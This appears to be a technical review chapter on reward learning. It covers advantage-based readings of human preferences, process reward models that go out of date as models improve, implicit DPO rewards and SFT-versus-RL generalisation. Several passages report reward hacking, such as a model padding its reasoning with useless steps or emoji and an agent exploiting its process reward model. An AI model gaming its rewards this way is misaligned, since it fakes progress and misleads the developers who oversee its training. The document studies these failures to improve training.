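It learned much more slowly, even in the continuing task. The agents took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspect that praise was again the cause. All values start at 0, so places where the agent has received praise look better than places it has never considered. The agent stays near the praised places, so the trainer has no chance to give feedback about the rest of the grid.

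This could be a serious problem after a change, because the detour is likely to run through places the agent has rarely visited. Starting with higher values for unknown places would encourage exploration, but an agent that explored everything would appear to ignore its trainer. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for practical applications at the time and left far-sighted learning from human feedback to future research.

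### Planning with learned advantages

Planning can also go wrong when people compare clips instead of pressing buttons. A learner may mistake their judgements about regret for judgements about reward, and so plan with approximate advantages. Knox and colleagues (2023) examine this mistake and what happens when the learned scores contain errors.

With exact advantages, planning matches greedy action because the highest score in each state is 0. Learned scores rarely meet this condition, but one can enforce it by subtracting each state's highest score from all the scores in that state:

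Â(s,a) − max Â(s,a′)

Here Â is the learned advantage, and the maximum is over all actions a′ in the state. In 90 small grids, this shift removed any difference between planning and acting greedily.

Knox and colleagues don't recommend the shift in practice. Acting greedily is simpler if people judge by regret, and the shift can remove the incentive to reach the goal if they judge by reward. On the five-place map, it would turn a true reward of −1 per step into 0 for every move, so the agent would have no reason to go anywhere. The shift is also bad for transfer because, like exact advantages, it guarantees that the agent keeps following the old policy wherever the old moves are still available.

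A less drastic fix is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for every extra step. The extra steps give the learner a fixed reference point, which clips of equal length otherwise lack. In 30 random grids, this greatly improved planning results, though it didn't bring every state's highest score exactly to 0.

The remaining errors can make the agent avoid the end of the task if any loop has a positive total reward, or seek the end if none does. Knox and colleagues therefore predicted that planning would do at least as well as greedy action when this bias suited the task, and no better when it didn't. Their summary table swaps the two methods, but their explanation supports the version given here.

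They tested the prediction in 1,080 runs, using 90 tiny grids, three amounts of training data, two clip lengths, and simulated preferences with and without noise. In a third of the grids, the best policy was to never finish. Planning and greedy action performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the difference was in the predicted direction. In the other two, both methods were nearly optimal.

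This is strong evidence that loops explain the differences, at least in grids of ten squares or fewer. The errors also made no difference in most runs, which is reassuring, but Knox and colleagues couldn't say in advance which way they would bias a learned reward. In another test on larger grids, greedy action did better than every method that required additional learning, so there was little reason to plan when the dynamics were fixed.

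### Why new dynamics can create new loops

The dynamics stayed the same after learning in all of these runs. Changing them can create new loops, where advantages from before the change are particularly unreliable.

In the old environment, the exact advantages around a loop add up to its true reward when nothing is random or discounted, because the state values cancel. Every loop on the five-place map has a reward of −1 per step, so the learned scores can be up to 1 too high at each step without giving any loop a positive total. After the wall goes up, a push against it still has a true reward of −1, but its stored score is 0, so there is no margin for error. The same is true of any loop that a change creates out of moves that used to be best.

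The next table shows what a planning agent does if learning has added the same constant to all the exact advantages.

| Constant added | Score per step of any loop before the wall | Behaviour before | Score of a push after the wall | Behaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | finishes | −0.5 | goes round through B |
| 0 | −1 | finishes | 0 | pushes forever |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | finishes | +0.5 | pushes forever |
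| +1.5 | +0.5 | never finishes | +1.5 | never finishes |

The first three versions all take the shortest route in the old environment, so tests there would reveal only the error in the last row. Of those three, only the version with a negative constant copes with the wall. A learned reward that works in the old environment can therefore still cause loops when the environment changes.

### Language models that repeat praised steps

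Language models can find similar loops when developers reward individual steps of their reasoning. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on mathematics problems. They rewarded it for correct final answers and added scores from a second model that judged whether each step was correct. The model learned to add acceptable but useless steps, such as "Understand pattern", and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. It solved fewer problems than a model rewarded only for correct answers.

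One of their remedies, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0. Most steps then score 0 and bad ones score below 0, so padding can't raise the total. This resembles the shift in Knox and colleagues' work, except that the threshold is the same everywhere. Another, called Delta, rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores. When these differences are added together, most of the scores cancel, much as they do in potential-based shaping. Both methods made training more stable.

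*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) scores a solution by its worst step instead of summing the scores of all its steps, so the model can't make up for a bad step by repeating good ones or adding padding. In their experiments, training on the sum collapsed almost immediately, while training on the worst step did about as well as rewarding correct answers, in 30% as many training steps. The judge can still be wrong about the worst step.

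Another option is to correct the judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained to write critiques like those of human reviewers began to repeat the same critique. The paper describes instructing the judge to check first for repeated arguments.

### Chat models and the advantage of a reply

Developers of chat models usually fit a scoring function to people's comparisons of replies and call the score a reward. A conversation has many turns, but they train the model on the score of the current reply alone, as if the discount factor γ were 0. Knox and colleagues point out that developers have not explained this choice. Comparisons of single replies can't determine which γ is right, because they lead to the same scoring function whatever γ is.

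If the score is an approximate advantage, it already takes later turns into account, and the choice of γ no longer matters. On this reading, a whole reply is one action, and the user is the environment that responds to it. The training procedure is the same under both readings, so the success of chat models can't show which is right. The evidence that people judge by regret comes mainly from simple tasks such as the delivery van task.

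Other researchers have built methods on this idea. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) trains a policy directly from comparisons without learning a reward, using the logarithm of the policy's action probabilities in place of the advantage. This is simpler than learning a reward and then planning, but the learner has no separate goal to use for planning again if the environment changes.

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) adds that the quality of a decision can depend on who carries out the rest of the task. It distinguishes the optimal advantage, which assumes optimal behaviour after the action, from a score that assumes the learner then follows its own policy. For the wavering novice on the five-place map, moving from S to A has an optimal advantage of 0. But the novice's expected return after that move is −4, 2 less than the best possible return from S. A score based on the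 novice's own policy becomes outdated as the novice improves.

If the advantage reading is correct, scores for a chat model's replies also depend on what people expected to happen next. Suppose people gave clarifying questions high scores because a user would normally answer them. If a developer then uses the model to process documents overnight, nobody will answer, but the questions will still have high scores. Further training on the same scores would reinforce the habit of asking.

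Adding up the scores over a long conversation would introduce another problem, because a constant added to every score could then change the best length for the conversation. The model gets a higher total by keeping the conversation going if typical scores are positive, and by ending it early if they are negative.

Knox and colleagues say one reason to learn an actual reward from the comparisons is that it generalises better to new dynamics. Finding a reward that fits judgements about regret is much harder for a chat model than for a delivery van, because every change to the candidate reward also changes the optimal advantages the method must estimate.

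## Scoring a language model's steps as the model improves

Scores for a language model's steps can go out of date even if its users and tasks stay the same, because the model gets better at finishing what it starts. For example, suppose a walking agent can reach its goal in 2 steps along a ledge or 4 steps by a detour, and loses 1 point per step. On the ledge, it slips with probability p and loses another 10 points if it does. Its expected total is −2 − 10p on the ledge and −4 on the detour, so the detour is better only while p is above 0.2.

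| Agent | Chance of a slip | Return on the ledge | Return on the detour | Advantage of the ledge | Advantage of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 0.5 | −7 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| Sure-footed | 0.05 | −2.5 | −4 | 0 | −1.5 |

"Avoid the ledge" is right for the clumsy agent but lowers the sure-footed agent's total reward by 1.5 per trip. The reward, −1 per step and −10 per slip, is correct for both. The advice stays right as the chance of slipping, p, falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and is wrong below that, so a test on a slightly improved agent wouldn't reveal the problem. If the sure-footed agent adds the clumsy agent's advantages to the true reward with weight w, the ledge totals −2.5 − 3w and the detour totals −4, so it takes the ledge only if w is below 0.5.

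When a language model solves a mathematics problem, each step of its solution is an action, and the state is the text so far. Taking an action just adds the new step to the text. These dynamics never change, so improvement affects only the policy. Suppose a problem has two possible first steps, and two models have these chances of reaching the right answer after each:

| First step | Weak model | Strong model |
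|---|---|---|
| Set up a short trick | 10% | 90% |
| Start a long calculation | 50% | 70% |

The trick is the ledge of this example. Scores based on the weak model's chances would steer the strong model towards the long calculation.

Optimal advantages would not go out of date, but they would be nearly useless here. An ideal model with enough room to keep writing could recover from almost any bad step by pointing out the mistake and starting again, so almost every step would have an optimal value of 1 and an advantage of 0. Useful scores have to reflect the abilities of some imperfect model, and a different model may later receive them.

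### How process reward models learn

An outcome reward model scores a complete solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Researchers first trained PRMs on human judgements of whether steps were correct. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) says that PRMs trained on PRM800K, a large set of these judgements, consistently did better than outcome reward models on reasoning tasks, but that the labelling was expensive.

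Math-Shepherd, a method that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes, makes the labels automatically. A "completer" model receives the problem and the solution so far, and writes N different endings. If K of them reach the right answer, the label for the latest step is

q̂ = K/N

The PRM then learns to predict these labels from the text. For each label, training reduces the loss

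−[q̂ log r + (1 − q̂) log(1 − r)]

where r is the PRM's prediction. On average, this loss is lowest when r equals the completer's true success rate. The PRM therefore learns Q^π, the value of a step for the model that completed it. If 12 of 16 endings are right, the label is 0.75, but a weaker completer might have produced a label of 0.25 for the same step.

A label based on sampled endings can also be wrong about whether a step is correct, since a strong model may notice and fix a mistake in the step, and a weak model may fail after a correct one. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) therefore combines sampled endings with another model's judgement of each step.

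Human labels avoid part of the problem. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that they don't tie a PRM to one policy, because a false equation is false whichever model wrote it. But people can label only the solutions they see. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports that a PRM trained on PRM800K was easy to exploit, even by sampling several solutions and picking the highest-scoring one. It suggests this happened because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions, while the new ones came from PaLM 2 models, which write differently.

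Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error into two parts. If model 1 supplied the labels and model 2 now writes the solutions, then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are the two models' chances of success from the same point. The first part is ordinary prediction error, which more data can reduce. The second remains even if the PRM predicts model 1's success perfectly.

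### Measuring progress with a different model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should measure how much it improves the chance of success, because a high chance of success after a step may only mean that the earlier steps were good. In their example, a search can keep only a few partial solutions. One new step lowers its solution's chance of success by 0.05, while another raises a less promising solution's chance by 0.20. Ranking the solutions by their chance of success keeps the first and discards the second.

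Progress is an advantage, and someone has to choose whose advantage to use. The model's own advantages add no new information during training, because ordinary reinforcement learning from outcomes already estimates them. Setlur and colleagues instead use a separate policy, which they call the prover and write as μ. They train a process advantage verifier (PAV) to predict the prover's advantage, and give each step the combined score

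Q^π(s,a) + αA^μ(s,a)

Here π is the model in training and α is the weight on progress.

A very strong prover is a poor measure of progress because it can succeed from almost anywhere. If the model merely restates the question, the prover still solves the problem, so its chance of success doesn't change. A very weak prover is just as uninformative because it fails from almost anywhere. The researchers also tried rewarding steps with a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance, and the resulting models only rephrased the question.

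One way to make a stronger prover from an existing model is to sample K endings and keep the best. If a single ending succeeds with probability q, and the choice among them is perfect, the new prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. For the two first steps above, this gives:

| Prover | Success after the trick | Success after the long calculation | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
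| Weak model, one ending | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| Weak model, best of 4 | 34% | 94% | 59 |
| Weak model, best of 32 | 97% | 100% | 3 |
| Strong model, one ending | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| Strong model, best of 4 | 99.99% | 99.2% | 0.8 |

Taking the best of 4 makes differences clearer for the weak model but almost erases them for the strong one. A rule for building provers that works early in training can therefore stop working as the model improves.

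Setlur and colleagues prove that a training update helps more when the prover gives clearly different scores to the steps the model might take, and less when the prover's ranking conflicts with the model's own. In the example, the weak model would be a bad prover for the strong one because it ranks the two steps in the wrong order. The strong model's own value is 0.2 higher for the trick than for the long calculation, while the prover's advantage is 0.4 higher for the long calculation. The combined score is higher for the trick only if α is below 0.5.

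This is consistent with the shaping theorem because Setlur and colleagues credit a step only with its own progress. Progress is a potential-based bonus whose potential is the prover's chance of success. Over a whole solution, the bonuses add up to the final result minus the prover's chance at the start, so crediting each step with all the later bonuses too would have the same effect as giving the outcome reward more weight. Crediting a step only with its own progress encourages the model to explore promising steps even in solutions that end badly, but it gives up the theorem's guarantee.

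### What the advantage verifiers achieved

The main experiments tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A search that used PAVs to keep the most promising partial solutions at each step was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions. It also used 1.5 to 5 times less computation.

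A weaker prover sometimes worked better than a stronger one. Among best-of-K versions of the 2B model, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32. When the researchers used the three models as provers for each other, the 9B model was the best prover for the 2B model, and the 27B model was the best for the 9B model. For the 27B model, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself.

The reinforcement learning experiments come closest to directly testing whether old scores still help a model as it improves. The 2B and 9B models trained with PAVs whose provers were versions of those models from earlier in training. Both models surpassed their provers within a few updates, but the scores continued to help even though the researchers kept the PAVs fixed. Final accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the models reached the same accuracy with about one-sixth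 as many samples. The 2B prover worked better than the 9B prover, even for training the 9B model.

These results show that step scores can still be useful after a learner overtakes the model used to produce them, but not how far ahead it can get. All the models came from one family, training and testing used the same kind of problem, and the outcome reward remained in the combined score throughout. The researchers also could not run a comparison in which the prover improved during training, and they leave open how to choose good provers for a model that keeps changing.

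Advantage labels may also make it easier to find mistakes. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares PRMs on ProcessBench, which tests whether they can find the first error in a solution. Training on sampled success rates gave an average score of 27.7 out of 100, while training on advantage labels gave 36.6. Both scores are low, and on the hardest of the four problem sets they were 18.9 and 23.1.

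### Old scores on other models

A PRM receives the problem and the steps so far, but usually not the name of the model that will write the rest. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested how much this matters. They had six models write solutions, sampled many endings from each step, and compared the endings' success rates with the predictions of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the best small PRMs available. The problems came from MATH500, which resembles the PRM's training data, and from AIME, a harder competition.

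The error in the next table is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates within groups of similar predictions. It ranges from 0 to 1.

| Model | Correct on the first try, MATH500 | Error on MATH500 | Error on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.284 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 0.476 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 0.401 |
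| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.508 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.355 |

Most of the errors were overestimates. On MATH500 they were largest for the weakest models, as expected if the labels came from a stronger model. Park and colleagues report the same tendency on AIME, but the largest errors in their AIME table are for the two R1 models, which are far from the weakest. When each group of predictions gets equal weight, Llama-3.2-1B again has the largest error, at 0.492 compared with 0.368 for R1-Qwen-7B. The PRM's scores on AIME were clearly too high, but the data don't show a simple relation between its error and a model's strength.

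Overestimated scores matter when a system uses them to decide how many attempts to make, but do no harm if it only ranks steps and the ranking is right. To have a 99% chance of at least one right answer, a model needs 7 attempts if each has a 50% chance of being right, and 90 if each has a 5% chance. Park and colleagues used scores from a process reward model (PRM) to set the number of attempts, up to a limit of 64. With the original scores, Llama-3.2-1B made about one attempt per MATH500 question and got 22.8% right. After the researchers sampled new success rates and retrained the PRM's final layer on them, Llama made about 41 attempts per question and got 46.2% right, close to the 47.6% it got with all 64.

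Qiao and colleagues separated the effect of changing the model from ordinary prediction error. They trained a process reward model (PRM) on problems with pictures. On familiar kinds of problem, the PRM's errors were centred on zero when the model that had supplied its training labels also wrote the endings of the solutions. When a weaker model with 2 billion parameters wrote the endings, the PRM overestimated the chance of success, and this bias was larger on unfamiliar problems.

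To correct for this, they train several PRMs and give more weight to those with lower predictions. This suits a switch to a weaker model. If the new model is stronger than the one that supplied the labels, the old scores will tend to be too low, and the correction will make them worse. Developers who reuse a PRM on an improving model need to correct the scores upward instead.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested seven PRMs with models from the Llama and Qwen families. Four PRMs, from the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math series, generally improved Llama-3.1-8B's results on MATH-500 as the search grew longer. The other three, Math-Shepherd and two RLHFlow PRMs, did worse than taking the most common answer. The successful PRMs were mostly built on Qwen models, so a PRM doesn't need to share a family with the model it scores. But they may also have been better PRMs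 overall, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of changing the model.

In one failure, a PRM from the RLHFlow series led the search to wrong answers by giving high scores to short solutions. Its training solutions averaged 237 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 333 for another PRM in the series that led to correct answers on the same problem.

Liu and colleagues also found that larger models benefited less from choosing each step with a PRM. Step-by-step search worked better than choosing among complete solutions for small Qwen models, but worse for large ones. At 72 billion parameters, choosing among complete solutions was best at every level of difficulty. This fits Sorg and colleagues' expectation that added rewards become less useful as an agent's limits disappear.

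Better models may also solve problems in a new style. Reasoning models often make a mistake and then go back to correct it, but many PRMs learned from data in which every step after the first error counted as wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) tested whether three PRMs could tell if a solution was correct, using one set of solutions with no errors and another in which the model made errors and then corrected them.

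| PRM | Accuracy with no errors | Accuracy with corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Training a model on such scores would discourage it from correcting itself. This might also explain the large errors for the R1 models on AIME, since those models learned from a reasoning model's output, but Park and colleagues didn't test this.

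Learning from a PRM can also move a model away from that PRM's training data. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that learned to exploit a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts. The paper's likely explanations are that the agent had drifted too far from those attempts and that there were too few of them. Its method trains a new PRM on the latest policy's attempts at each stage, which keeps the scores current but requires collecting new data. Changing the kind of task also causes problems. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) reports that many PRMs for mathematics or web navigation had trouble exceeding 55% accuracy on steps that use software tools.

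### DeepSeek's case for outcome rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and given them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) collects its reasons:

- it is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning;
- it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct;
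- a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs a system for retraining it.

The last reason is largely that the PRM's scores go out of date. If a model keeps finding steps that the PRM overrates, someone has to keep relabelling steps and retraining the PRM. Checking a final answer against the known solution remains correct however good the model becomes. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in its large-scale reasoning training for the same reason, although checking final answers works only for problems whose answers a program can verify.

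Outcome rewards, which only check answers, also couldn't teach a model to make its reasoning readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, an earlier version, was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered performance, but people preferred the result. Readability here is part of the goal, as smooth motion is for an owner who values it for its own sake.

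Later work supports DeepSeek's worry about hacking. Gao and colleagues' model, for example, padded its solutions with useless steps. *PRPO* (2026) describes models that collapse early when trained only on process rewards, and attributes this to scores that fluctuate from step to step. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can lead to overly long reasoning unless something else limits it.

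The usual response has been to keep step scores but give the final outcome priority over them. PRPO shifts a solution's step scores according to its final result. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a check of the final answer to control when step rewards count. Posterior GRPO, a method for writing code, rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. In all three methods, feedback about how to do the task supplements a stated goal.

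Newer methods also reduce the work of keeping a PRM up to date. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) calls process supervision "dense but hard to refresh" and describes PRIME, a method that addresses this. PRIME learns step scores from outcomes alone and updates them using the current model's own solutions, so nobody has to label steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to judge each step in writing and then predict whether the final answer is right, rewarding it only for that prediction. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to find errors well from only 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong. The method relies on step judgements helping with the final prediction, because the reward doesn't correct them where they don't help.

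*rePIRL* (2026), which learns a process reward model (PRM) by inverse reinforcement learning, provides the clearest evidence against "inevitably". The researchers froze the PRM and used it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH, with no outcome reward. On three sets of problems, the new model did about as well as one trained with outcome rewards. Ni and colleagues ran the same kind of check on robots.

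The fresh learner was the same base model the PRM was built from, so this is weak evidence about stronger models. A comparison with training on random rewards would also help. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* cites a finding that an older family, Qwen2.5-Math, improved substantially even with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models didn't. Setlur and colleagues and rePIRL both show that hacking is avoidable in small models over limited training, but neither tested the much larger scale of training that DeepSeek's claim was about.

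### The reward inside a preference-trained model

Some developers never train a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts a chat model directly so that it favours the replies people preferred. It assumes an ideal policy that maximises reward while paying a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this training. That policy is

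π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = r(x,y) − β log Z(x)

The left side is the implicit reward, which is positive for replies that training made more likely and negative for replies it made less likely.

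It can be read as an advantage because β log Z(x) is the value of the prompt, which is the most reward the model can expect there after the penalty is subtracted. AIRL's log π* had the same form, but without a reference model.

In theory, this advantage carries over well for complete replies. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two replies, and training changes their probabilities to 80% and 20%. With β = 1, their implicit rewards are 0.47 and −0.92, which differ by 1.39. If the reference model had already given the better reply 80% of the time, the same true reward would produce implicit rewards of 0.16 and −1.22, which also differ by 1.39. Changing the reference model changes only the baseline for the prompt, so the ranking of the replies stays the same.

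Scores for parts of a reply are less stable. Up to a constant for the prompt, the implicit reward of an unfinished reply is

β log E_ref[e^(r/β)]

where the average is over the ways the reference model might finish it. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β = 1, the two first steps from the earlier example score as follows:

| First step | With the weak model as reference | With the strong model as reference |
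|---|---|---|
| Set up the trick | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| Start the long calculation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The ranking reverses, as it did for the ledge. Even if training was perfect, an implicit reward's scores for individual steps can therefore become outdated while its scores for whole solutions remain valid.

### Why implicit rewards are sensitive to wording

Earlier studies found that implicit rewards usually rank new replies less accurately than explicit reward models do. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Both kinds can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons, but an explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole reply, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of the reply's words.

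One suggested explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. The researchers tested this on the task of finding a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is much easier than finding one. The implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, but couldn't produce a single one. This contradicts the suggested explanation, because the model didn't need to learn to write correct answers in order to recognise them.

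Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on particular words. Training an explicit model to score a good reply higher also raises its scores for replies with similar internal representations, which tend to have similar meanings. Training an implicit model makes the words of the good reply more probable. Because probabilities have to add up to 1, other words that would have fitted in the same place, including synonyms, become less probable.

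This effect can be strong. In a small experiment, researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds were always right on those replies. When the replies were paraphrased, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models almost always preferred disagreement and were right only about 2% of the time.

The researchers then trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on general chat or on mathematics. They tested the models on the same kind of data as in training, on replies with different wording, and on different subjects. For chat, the reworded replies were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish.

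| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New subjects (mathematics and code) | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New subjects (chat and code) | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Implicit rewards did worse with new wording in both cases. They did not do worse with new subjects, and they did clearly better there after training on chat. Razin and colleagues don't explain that advantage. The difficulty of the test sets probably played a part, because the implicit models scored higher on the new subjects than on data like their training data.

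As a model improves, it may express the same reasoning in new words, in which case an explicit reward is the safer choice. But the researchers scored only complete replies and didn't test how well either kind of reward works as a model gets better at finishing a solution.

### Moving a log-ratio to another model

The logarithm of the ratio between a trained model's probabilities and its reference model's, or log-ratio, can also serve as a reward for a different model. This is attractive because preference training is cheaper on a small model. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) trains a strong model towards

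π_strong(y|x) ∝ π_strong,ref(y|x) · [π_weak(y|x) / π_weak,ref(y|x)]^(β/λ)

where λ sets how strongly the weak model's preferences count. If β = λ and training doubled the weak model's probability of a reply, the strong model's probability also doubles, before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The strong model keeps its own knowledge and copies only the change.

If training made a weak model three times as likely to write a good proof, that ratio can still be useful to a model that writes good proofs often. Using the ratio is different from imitating the weak model, which may still be unlikely to write a good proof.

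*W2S-AlignTree* (2025) gives two assumptions under which the weak model's log-ratio is proportional to the strong model's true reward, apart from a constant. The first is that the weak trained model's probabilities are proportional to the ideal strong model's probabilities raised to some power. The second is that the two reference models are related in the same way, with the same power. Dividing the first relation by the second gives the result. But these assumptions already require the two models to agree about which replies are better. The first fails if the weak model can't tell a subtle correct proof from a wrong one, and a strong model most needs good feedback in such cases.

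*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) shows the limits in flow models, which turn noise into a finished output in stages. At an unfinished stage, the weak pair's ratio is an average of e^(r/β) over the weak model's possible endings, divided by a constant. The ratio therefore depends on how the weak model would finish, and this same dependence reversed the ranking of the trick and the long calculation. It can affect methods that use the log-ratio to guide each step, but not methods that score only finished replies.

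In the paper's experiments, the transfer worked when the strong model's output stayed within the range that both weak models covered, and failed outside it. Suppose a strong language model writes a proof, and the weak trained model gives it a probability of one in a billion while the weak reference model gives it one in a trillion. The ratio of a thousand looks like strong approval, but it may be only noise because neither weak model learned from anything like that proof. As the strong model improves, it will probably write more such proofs, and the reward from the weak models will become less reliable for its most original work.

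## Training language models for one set of rules or tools and testing on another

A language model can also start to fail because its task changes, for example when a company renames the functions its software agents call. Researchers usually test this after training has finished, so the results show which habits each training signal produced. Even a correct reward can produce habits that fail when the task changes, as it did for the agent that ran past the coin.

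### A card game and a walk through New York

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate correct answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it learns from rewards for its own answers. The paper tests both methods on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and pictures.

One task was a card game in which the model had to make 24 from the numbers on four cards, using each number once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of them. The prompt always stated the current rule. For an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, one answer is 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 under the training rule and 3 × (13 − 6 + 1) under the test rule. In RL, a correct equation earned 5 points and a wrong one lost up to 3.

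The other task was to follow written directions through the streets of New York. In training, the model chose turns such as "north" or "southeast". The test used the same streets, but the model chose turns such as "left" or "slightly right". The directions included lines such as "turn left to face east", which give the correct turn in both vocabularies, so the model mainly had to use the words the prompt allowed.

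The navigation reward was strategy feedback because it gave 1 point for each correct action and took away 1 for each wrong one. So only the card game compares imitation with outcome reward.

Both methods used the same amount of computation and started from the same model, which had already gone through some SFT. The table shows the share of hands solved, or of steps taken correctly, under the changed rules.

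| Task | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT made performance worse in all four cases, but RL helped only modestly in the card game, where the model still failed on about 85% of hands. Chu and colleagues plot the scores under the training rules as curves, and they single out the picture version of the card game as the task where SFT couldn't match RL even under those rules. No SFT run on that task scored above about 30%.

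The fall to 1.3% in navigation probably overstates how much the model had forgotten. Chu and colleagues show one failure in which the model outputs "northwest" even though the prompt allows only relative turns. The example routes begin with a turn, and repeated wrong answers end the attempt, so a model that keeps using the old direction words may never reach the steps where "forward" is still correct.

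RL also did better when only the pictures changed. After training on black cards, the RL model solved 41.2% of hands with red cards, and the SFT model solved 13.7%. But RL's success depended on how much SFT came first. RL failed completely on a model with no SFT, because the model's rambling answers earned no useful reward. It also couldn't restore performance under new rules when it started from a model with far too much SFT.

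The two methods also used different training data. SFT trained the model on one expert answer per problem, while RL trained it on its own attempts and messages about its mistakes. When Chu and colleagues added mistakes and messages to the SFT data, the model still got worse under the new rule. They concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself, but the added examples still used only one rule.

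### What better demonstrations change

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the failure comes from prompts that never vary. If every training example states the same rule, a model can ignore that part of the prompt and still get every answer right.

They tested this with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In one Sokoban test, the prompt replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with numbers. After SFT on bare answers, Qwen2.5-7B solved none of these puzzles. When the researchers kept the new prompt but had the grader accept only the old words, the model solved 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it kept answering with the old words instead of the numbers.

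To fix this, they gave the four directions random new names in each training example and varied the values of the jacks, queens and kings. They also tried training on worked reasoning instead of answers alone. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Sokoban, usual names | Sokoban, new symbols | Cards, J, Q, K = 10 | Cards, J, Q, K = 5 | Cards, J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
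| SFT on bare answers | 98% | 0% | 61% | 23% | 6% |
| The same, with varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 78% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 100% | 22% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Worked reasoning and varied prompts | 100% | 100% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| RL after a little SFT | 90% | 55% | 93% | 80% | 80% |

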